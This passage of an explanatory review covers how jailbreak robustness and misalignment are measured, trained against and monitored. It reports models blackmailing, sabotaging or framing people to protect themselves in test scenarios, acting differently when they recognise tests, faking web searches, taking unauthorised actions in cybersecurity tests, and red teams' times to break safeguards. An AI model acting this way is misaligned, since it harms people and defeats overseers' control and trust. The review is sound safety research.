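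### From one attempt to many

The earlier example of 100 tries used a general formula for the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, each with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)^n

OpenAI reports that in an automated test, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside content. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of working, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

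Real attempts vary in their chance of success. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an automated attack on six older models succeeded after different numbers of attempts. The last column shows the formula's prediction from the average success rate of a single attempt.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Predicted from the average |
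|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% |
| 100 | 79% | Almost 100% |

The formula overestimates success because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose half of all requests succeed on 60% of attempts and the other half on 0.4%. The average is about 30%, so the formula would predict near-certain success within 100 attempts. But while nearly all the easy requests would succeed, only a third of the hard ones would, for a total of about 66%. To forecast the effect of many attempts, a researcher needs to know how success rates vary across requests, especially at the extremes.

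### Forecasting the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate those extremes from a test with no failures. The method gives each prompt an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses almost every time may still have a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is more informative than recording only that the model refused.

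The researchers forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of the n prompts gets one answer: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous, because small chances add up over many prompts.

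To forecast beyond the test, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For the most dangerous prompts, they expect a straight-line relationship:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

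Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 100 prompts works once in a million tries (10^−6) and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore work about once in 60 tries, although a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

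The researchers tested their forecasts on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. Some forecasts missed by far more, since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts did so 72% of the time.

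Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not change their prompts in response to the model. They acknowledge that real adversaries may do so. The method therefore addresses the difference in scale between testing and use, but not the difference in content that the distributional-gap argument is about.

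### Whether repeated attacks follow a power law

Other researchers have studied attackers who try many random variations of the same harmful request, and several reported that success follows a power law. Suppose the share of requests for which no variation has succeeded falls in proportion to N^−ν, where N is the number of variations tried. With ν = 0.5, trying a hundred times as many variations would cut that share to a tenth. A developer could measure ν with a small test and use it to calculate the share for larger N.

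Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that ν is constant. The paper borrows a "trap model" from the physics of glass, where a particle is stuck until it happens to get enough energy to cross a barrier. The chance that variation a of request b gets a harmful answer is

p = min(1, e^(−α_b − η_{b,a}/T))

Here α_b is a fixed barrier for the request, η_{b,a} is a second barrier that varies randomly from one variation to the next, and T is the temperature setting, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across a set of requests.

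In this model, the attack breaks the easy requests first and leaves the hard ones, but extremely high barriers are rarer than a power law would require, so the exponent rises as the attack continues. In tests on one small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, it rose from 0.1 after two variations to more than 2 after a few hundred. Ten times as many variations leave about 79% of the resisting requests unbroken at an exponent of 0.1, and 1% at an exponent of 2. A developer who measured the exponent early and treated it as fixed would badly overestimate the language model's resistance.

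Biroli fitted the model to the results of up to 100 variations of 400 requests and used it to forecast the results of 10,000 variations. For two Qwen models, the forecast share of requests they would resist was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2. A model from earlier in 2026, which does imply a fixed power law, was wrong by a factor of about 1.7 for one and 2 for the other.

The paper also offers an explanation for reports that success eventually speeds up to an exponential rate. With only 400 requests, the hardest one eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining resistance. From then on, the curve describes that request rather than the model's general behaviour. A larger set of requests would delay this change.

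The absolute success rates are less reliable than the shape of the curve. Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe, but in an audit, human reviewers agreed with only 14% of its flags. A stricter judge flagged 0.3%, and reviewers agreed with 79% of those. The trap model still forecast well with the stricter judge's labels, so its main advantage doesn't seem to depend on the first judge's mistakes.

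Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of a request, which an outsider cannot do to a closed model. A smaller check that altered the text of requests had similar results. The models had between 3 and 9 billion weights. The theory does not cover attacks that learn from earlier failures.

Jones and colleagues' method forecasts a different quantity, the success probability of the worst prompt in a large collection, so Biroli's results do not refute it. But those results are a reason to be wary of extending any straight line far beyond the data. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, while a widely used model can receive billions of requests a day.

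### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make the test distribution more realistic by building tests from real traffic. OpenAI published an early version of this approach in December 2025, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a fuller one. The researchers take conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then labels the replies, and the share it labels as misbehaviour is the forecast. After release, the researchers measure the real rate in the same way. OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

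The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues compared replayed conversations with OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations, in 13 of the categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half. The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 categories, and the difficult conversations did so in 7.

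Forecasts of the exact rate were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Replaying conversations beat that assumption mainly in categories where the rate changed a lot. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real systems, not from changes in what users asked.

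Models are also less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests. A detector classified 5.1% of them as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could therefore get a misleadingly good score on conventional tests.

The main weakness of the OpenAI sample for estimating misuse is that it excludes the API, the Codex coding agent, business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. Four fifths of the banned users in Anthropic's study had misused a coding agent, so much of the comparable activity at OpenAI may be missing. Criminals also have good reason to choose temporary chats, which the sample does not cover.

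Replaying an agent's work is harder because the new model may run commands that the old one never ran. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original code and records of past results. When a detector was given a real session and a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

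Outside researchers can use WildChat instead of private traffic, but the errors are larger. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found that the errors were about 37 times larger in the categories most connected with agents than in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages.

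Simulations are still unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling in the final estimate, but that would help only with risks that appear in old conversations.

### How long experts need

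The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures the effort needed to defeat leading models' safeguards. Its red team looks for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, and records how much expert time this takes. A jailbreak counts only if it reliably produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the team had found one in every system it had tested.

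The time needed to break a system varied widely. For biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, the team broke one leading system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking a system released six months later took more than 7 hours and required a new method.

Progress against biological misuse did not necessarily extend to other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness, and AISI attributes the best results to the effort companies put into their defences.

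*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May carried by The Star, gives a more recent figure. AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. The subject was different from that of the seven-hour result, and the article does not say whether the jailbreak was universal, so the shorter time does not mean that safeguards had become weaker. Six hours may even be an improvement, given how quickly AISI had broken defences outside biology before.

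Each of these times comes from one team working on one system, so luck and skill could change it considerably. The times also leave out much of the automated work. In another test in the same article, the team used an algorithm to send thousands of questions. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool could sharply reduce the expert time needed, even if the safeguards had not changed.

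### What holds up when attackers adapt

Adaptive attackers favour inputs that work, so records of past attacks become less representative once a defence changes. In the illustration with 1,000 successful attacks, suppose the developer blocks every known family. If attackers carried on as before, about 4% of their attacks would still work, all from new families. But attackers who noticed which attacks worked would send more of them, so the 4% would no longer be a useful forecast.

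The limit from a clean test remains valid for the kinds of prompts in that test, so the test is still useful for checking that a new version has not become worse. Forecasts from replayed conversations should also be fairly accurate for ordinary users, who are not searching for weaknesses. Neither method gives an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

Expert time and adaptive red teaming are better suited to that problem because the attackers adapt during the measurement. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with automated attackers that could respond to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training and says they were quite different from the ones it trained against. Astra did better than earlier models, which is some evidence that its training had generalised, but the result depends on how good the attackers were and how many attempts they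 had.

A successful attack in seven hours shows that a team with those skills and tools needs at most seven hours, but another team might need less. Evaluators could time the same team, with the same tools, on an old system and a new one to separate the effect of better safeguards from that of better attack tools.

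## Training methods meant to generalise further

Developers cannot collect an example of every attack, so they need training that also works against attacks it didn't include. Some researchers have added more kinds of attack to the training data. Others have added reasoning about rules, or text about the principles behind them. How well these methods seem to work depends heavily on how much the tests differed from the training data.

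### More varied attacks

In 2024 the WildTeaming project gathered jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations and combined them to write new attacks. The resulting public training set, WildJailbreak, also includes harmless requests written in the style of attacks, to limit over-refusal. Chang and colleagues' results for small models showed that the training set's variety did not guarantee better protection.

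*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of variety more directly. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The researchers trained such models to refuse one kind of attack at a time, then three kinds together. They took the harmful requests from AdvBench and held out 100 for testing. The table shows how often Qwen3-30B-A3B gave a harmless answer to each kind of attack, and how often it refused legitimate requests.

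| Attacks in training | Disguised text | Fictional scenario | Persuasion | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Disguised text | 100% | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| Fictional scenario | 2% | 100% | 19% | 9% |
| Persuasion | 0% | 6% | 100% | 16% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |

Training on one attack gave complete protection against that attack and usually little against the others. Training on the mixture protected against all three, but the mixture seems to have contained the same three kinds of attack as the test, so only the harmful requests were new. Some of those requests may have closely resembled ones used in training, since Golchin and Wetter found many near-duplicates in AdvBench.

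The researchers also tested a smaller model, OLMoE, on requests from a separate dataset. After training on the mixture, it gave harmless answers to 99% of the disguised requests, 97% of the fictional scenarios and 87% of the persuasion attempts, so the protection carried over to new subjects. Whether it would carry over to a fourth kind of attack is unclear. Results for conversations were weaker. On a fixed set of multi-turn jailbreaks, OLMoE gave harmless answers 68% of the time and Qwen 76%. A version of the method extended to conversations raised the share of harmless answers from 20% to between 45% and 55% against an adaptive attacker that used several turns.

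Liang and colleagues also found that good scores can come from a shortcut. When they trained all of OLMoE's weights in the ordinary way, the router learned to send attacks to experts that already refused, and the experts responsible for harmful answers changed too little. When they checked this by making the trained model use its original routing, the share of harmless answers fell from 99% or more to between 54% and 61%.

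Their own method avoids the shortcut by keeping the router fixed while it retrains only the experts that successful attacks activate unusually often. It then trains the router to treat an attack more like the plain request behind it. With the original routing restored, this model still gave harmless answers at least 94% of the time. The researchers also built an attack designed to bypass the retrained experts. It succeeded 12% of the time against the model trained with their method and 60% against the one trained the ordinary way, although the two models scored almost identically on the standard attacks. That attack needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for closed models.

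### Reasoning about rules before answering

OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, published in December 2024, taught models the company's written safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before answering. A written rule can cover a request unlike any of the training examples, provided the model recalls and applies it.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, investigated why plain refusal training generalises less well. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with short refusals and on 30,000 helpful examples. Plain harmful requests succeeded 3.5% of the time against the trained model, while four kinds of attack absent from the training data succeeded between 45.5% and 92% of the time.

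More examples of the same type did not reliably help. When the researchers increased the number of harmful requests from 800 to 5,000 and added more helpful examples, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 66% to 50%, but the rate for jailbreaks collected online rose from 31.5% to 45.5%.

They argue that the model already knows enough to recognise these attacks, but relies on superficial cues because short refusals are so easy to learn. Part of their evidence is that when they sampled 64 answers to each attack and scored only the best one, the success rates of the four unfamiliar attacks fell to between 5% and 32%.

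This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it may seem, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time would refuse at least once in 64 answers with a probability of 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. Repeated attempts also help real attackers, who need only one harmful answer. More convincing evidence is that, inside the model, plain harmful requests were clearly separate from helpful ones, but the unfamiliar attacks overlapped with the helpful requests, much as Jain and colleagues had found.

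The researchers' remedy, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, has three steps:

1. They add guidelines to each harmful request and have GPT-4o write a response that reasons step by step, assesses its own safety and then refuses.
2. Other models check the responses and keep those that both follow the guidelines and refuse.
3. The researchers remove the guidelines from the requests and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to reason this way without being told to.

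The table compares attack success rates after refusal training and after training with reasoning.

| Attack | 8B, refusal training | 8B, with reasoning | 70B, refusal training | 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
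| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

The harmful requests were the same in both cases and included none of the disguised attacks, so the reasoning itself improved generalisation. The reasoning helped least against persuasion, where the prompt gives a plausible reason to comply. A model may have no way to check whether that reason is true, even if it considers it carefully.

An automated attack that rewrote its prompts succeeded 68% of the time against the 8B model with reasoning and 96% of the time against the version with refusal training. Most of the successful prompts used invented roles or scenarios, so Wang and colleagues placed a guideline about these before each request. The rate fell to 14% for the model with reasoning and stayed at 96% for the refusal-trained model. The attack was no longer unfamiliar in this second test, because they had written the guideline after reading the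 successful prompts. But the result suggests that a developer could respond to some new attacks by changing a few sentences instead of retraining the model.

Training with reasoning did not always work best. On Llama-3-8B, two methods that directly train a model's internal activations reduced the success rate of persuasion to 2% and 4%, while training with reasoning left it at 26%.

### Examples close to the test and examples far from it

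*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of training data. Its goal was to stop Claude models from misbehaving on their own initiative, so its main test has no attacker. The results are useful evidence of how safety training generalises, but much weaker evidence of how well a model resists jailbreaks.

In the test's fictional scenarios, a model works as an agent with a goal and finds that it could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work.

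Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame the misbehaviour on a gap in safety training, which for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think that in unfamiliar agent settings the models fell back on expectations learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

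The researchers first tried training on scenarios very similar to the test, using only responses in which the model behaved well. This had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to be open and oppose deception, and deleted it before training. The model behaved well in both sets, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. The table gives average misbehaviour rates for Claude Sonnet 4.

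| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

The advice examples looked quite different from the test, because the user had the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. In one example, a security architect at a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The model declines to set a number, explores why the existing limit was introduced, and suggests ways to speed up decisions while keeping people in charge.

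To create this data, Claude drafted and revised a question, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Rewriting the answers mattered far more than revising the questions. The trained model misbehaved 19% of the time when the answers were not rewritten, almost as often as with no added data, compared with 2% when the questions were not revised.

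The larger set of similar scenarios and the advice examples seemed to work equally well on the main test. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that checked for a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Training on similar scenarios had therefore made the main test less useful as a warning of wider misbehaviour.

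Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. That score is weak evidence of general good conduct for Haiku 4.5 because, unlike later models, it had also trained on similar scenarios.

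However, the researchers created the advice examples with the tested failure in mind. They told Claude they were worried about a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests, and asked for relevant principles. They also compared many datasets by their results on the main test. The training carried over from advice to action, but the researchers already knew which failure they wanted to prevent. A developer facing an unknown kind of jailbreak might not know which principles to teach. For a specific known jailbreak, Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible.

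The researchers also tried a simpler change to reinforcement learning. Most of the training exercises contained a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, with little or no other instruction. They left these requests unchanged but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation). Although the model never needed the tools, its behaviour on the main test improved faster. The effect was small, but it suggests that part of the gap between chat and agent settings may come from superficial differences that are easy to cover in training.

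### Documents about values

A model can also learn principles from ordinary-looking text before it sees any examples of good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AI systems behaving well. They trained models on this material and then on a small, generic set of conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, models that had read documents about the constitution kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

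Training on such documents between pretraining and safety training is called midtraining. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows why it might help. The researchers trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on identical conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

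The conversations fitted both explanations, and the documents influenced which one the model learned. Refusal examples are ambiguous in the same way, since they can fit both a rule about serious harm and a cruder cue such as alarming words.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to a version of the test that Anthropic used. Their documents explained why an AI system should accept being replaced and why good ends do not justify harmful means. The examples that followed were short conversations without tools. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour.

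| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The benefit may shrink as the number of examples grows. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost the same low rate without the documents as with them. Both rates were too close to zero for the test to distinguish the two versions.

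The researchers also compared a document containing five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B this occurred 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. The result suggests that covering more cases with detailed rules helps, but that giving reasons can help a model apply the rules it has.

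### Rewarding general traits

OpenAI has tried to reward good character directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and computing power.

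The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, harmful advice and cheating on tasks. If the training had made no difference, the model would be expected to do better on about half. However, many of the benchmarks measure related behaviour, so their results are not independent, and the count does not show how large the gains were.

Training on health conversations alone also improved results on deception and other matters outside health, and training without any health or science conversations still improved results on health. These are harder tests than holding back some conversations from each subject, because the training included no trait examples from the subject being tested.

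In some tests, Jagadeesh and colleagues told the models to adopt harmful personas, such as one that gives misleading medical advice. These prompts damaged the trait-trained model's answers less than the other model's, while prompts that encouraged helpful behaviour worked about equally well on both. The trait-trained model also resisted later training on bad medical advice more than a model that had undergone no reinforcement learning, but ordinary reinforcement learning might explain some or all of that difference.

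Outside researchers have partly reproduced the work. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, found the same broad gains and greater resistance to harmful personas on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The results were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their generated conversations were not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

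More direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for ten problems, including compliance with jailbreaks. The agents proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, checked its benchmark scores and tried again. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. The approach requires a benchmark that already measures the failure, so it is better suited to closing known gaps than to finding new ones.

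### Why the results differ

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose good actions, a second copy on the same number about systems that chose bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other problems.

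On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, and the copy trained on documents about good behaviour answered best. In more realistic chat tests, that copy and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour mostly did about equally well. Average results on tests of agents did not differ significantly between the three copies. On one broad chat benchmark, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour behaved better than the copy trained on documents about good behaviour.

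The amount of text probably does not explain why OpenAI's results differ from Anthropic's. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents per copy, roughly as many as in Anthropic's largest collections and far more than the 41 million that Li and colleagues used in their main scaling experiment.

A more likely explanation is the training that came after the documents. OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of good conduct and found that neither came close to the combined result on its own. A model may need examples to connect what it has read about good behaviour with its own behaviour. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues lowered the blackmail rate with documents followed only by generic conversations.

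The documents also differed in content. Anthropic's discussed the principles of a particular assistant, Claude, and the model then learned to answer as Claude. Most of OpenAI's were fictional scenarios about various AI systems, so they less clearly described the model being trained. Even Anthropic's models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, which suggests that a model can learn about a character without fully adopting it.

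The choice of test also affects the results. Blackmail was one of the few chat tests on which OpenAI found a clear benefit. The copy trained on good documents did better than the copy trained on bad ones, and both did better than the copy trained on neither. Anthropic's researchers relied heavily on blackmail and similar scenarios, and Li and colleagues' documents addressed the motives behind such behaviour. The findings therefore conflict less than the headline results suggest, because they are most similar where the tests overlap and OpenAI tested a wider range of behaviour.

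Another possible cause is the model that writes the training responses. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced blackmail by a version of Gemini largely to the "teacher" model whose responses it had trained on. For some small sets of prompts, switching to another teacher removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. Two teams using the same prompts and filter could get different results because their teachers differed. The teacher's influence may also help explain why Anthropic gained little from keeping only the well-behaved responses but a lot from rewriting them.

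Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, *Teaching Claude Why* had presented methods that generalised surprisingly well. The two findings can both be true, because those methods stood out from many attempts that worked less well, and good results on one family of tests leave much behaviour unexamined.

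Serious failures continued in settings that the blackmail test did not cover. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Anthropic blames poor operational security as well as the models. These incidents do not show whether any training method worked, because nobody knows how the models would have behaved without it. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both are close to what the blackmail test was meant to detect.

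## Detection and response after deployment

Even the best of these training methods can fail against attacks that nobody foresaw. Developers therefore also look for unfamiliar inputs while a system is in use, update its classifiers when a new attack succeeds, and check who is using it.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much an input differs from the data it was built on, so unlike a guard classifier, it needs no examples of harm.

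One common score is the Mahalanobis distance. The developer runs many safe conversations through a model, records the activations in its last layer, and calculates their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary and which ones vary together. A new conversation with activations a then scores

D(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

With a single activation, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose there are two unrelated activations with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a new conversation is 5 above the mean on both. Its D is √(5² + 0.5²), or about 5.02. Nearly all of that comes from the activation that varies less, where a difference of 5 is very unusual.

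Another score is perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues calculated it from pairs of tokens, but a developer can also train a language model on safe conversations and measure how badly it predicts a new conversation.

Commercial guard models have been trained on so much safety data that researchers can't easily find a kind of failure that is new to them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guards on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data and used them as the test sets of a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

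They added the two kinds of score together:

combined score = guard score + w × detector score

They chose the largest weight w that did not reduce detection of familiar harm, so they did not use the seven unfamiliar failures to choose it. They then set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of harmful conversations flagged by a guard based on Gemma 2 9B, alone and with both detectors.

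| Test set | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

The published averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, include the familiar kinds of harm. For the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the average rises from 31.3% to 39.2%.

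Most of these sets contain misbehaviour by the model, so the jailbreak result is the most relevant to attackers. The improvement of 24 percentage points is large, but this guard had not been trained on any jailbreaks. A commercial guard would probably start from a higher rate and might gain less. Detectors also improved results with little extra compute. In another family of models, a guard with 1.5 billion weights and a detector did at least as well on average as a guard with 32 billion weights and no detector.

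Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training could have the same effect. For each unfamiliar failure, they trained one guard on the other six kinds together. They compared it with six guards, each trained on one of those kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. If guards learned something general from variety, the single guard should have caught more. It did for hidden tool use and scheming, but for most failures the results were similar. The comparison may understate the benefit of variety, because six guards that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%.

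### Unfamiliar inputs can be harmless

To measure false positives, the researchers translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with the perplexity detector and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis detector.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data reduced its false positives to 7.6% without lowering average detection, so a developer could fix this kind of mistake quickly after noticing it. But the fix may also make harmful requests in Swahili look more familiar, and MOOD has no test set to measure this.

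Familiar inputs can also be harmful. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and the conversations were safe, so the guard learned to treat tool calls as safe. When a model lies about a failed call, only a few words are unusual, and the perplexity score averages them with the rest of the conversation. The false claims of permission in the Cisco Talos logs would be even harder to detect, because a real owner might write the same thing.

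A detector is therefore more useful for choosing conversations to review than for blocking them automatically. Even review can take a lot of work, because at a false positive rate of 1%, a service with a million safe conversations a day would have to check 10,000 of them.

### Updating the classifier after an attack

When a new attack succeeds, the developer can use it to improve the classifier:

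1. Monitoring, an outside researcher or a bug bounty programme brings the attack to the developer's attention.
2. A language model writes variants of the attack that ask for other kinds of harm.
3. The developer retrains the classifier on these variants and on harmless requests, then adjusts the threshold to limit false positives.
4. The developer tests and deploys the new version.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) simulated this process with six kinds of jailbreak, including encodings and gradual escalation over several turns. For each kind, they generated 1,000 variants of one successful example. Retraining a guard on these variants reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold for new requests using the same kinds of attack, and more than 15-fold for modified versions of the attacks. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

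Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard trained on repeated copies of the original example, compared with 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 variants. Automatically written text filters also worked well against the original kinds of attack, but they lost much more of their effectiveness than the guard did when the attacks changed.

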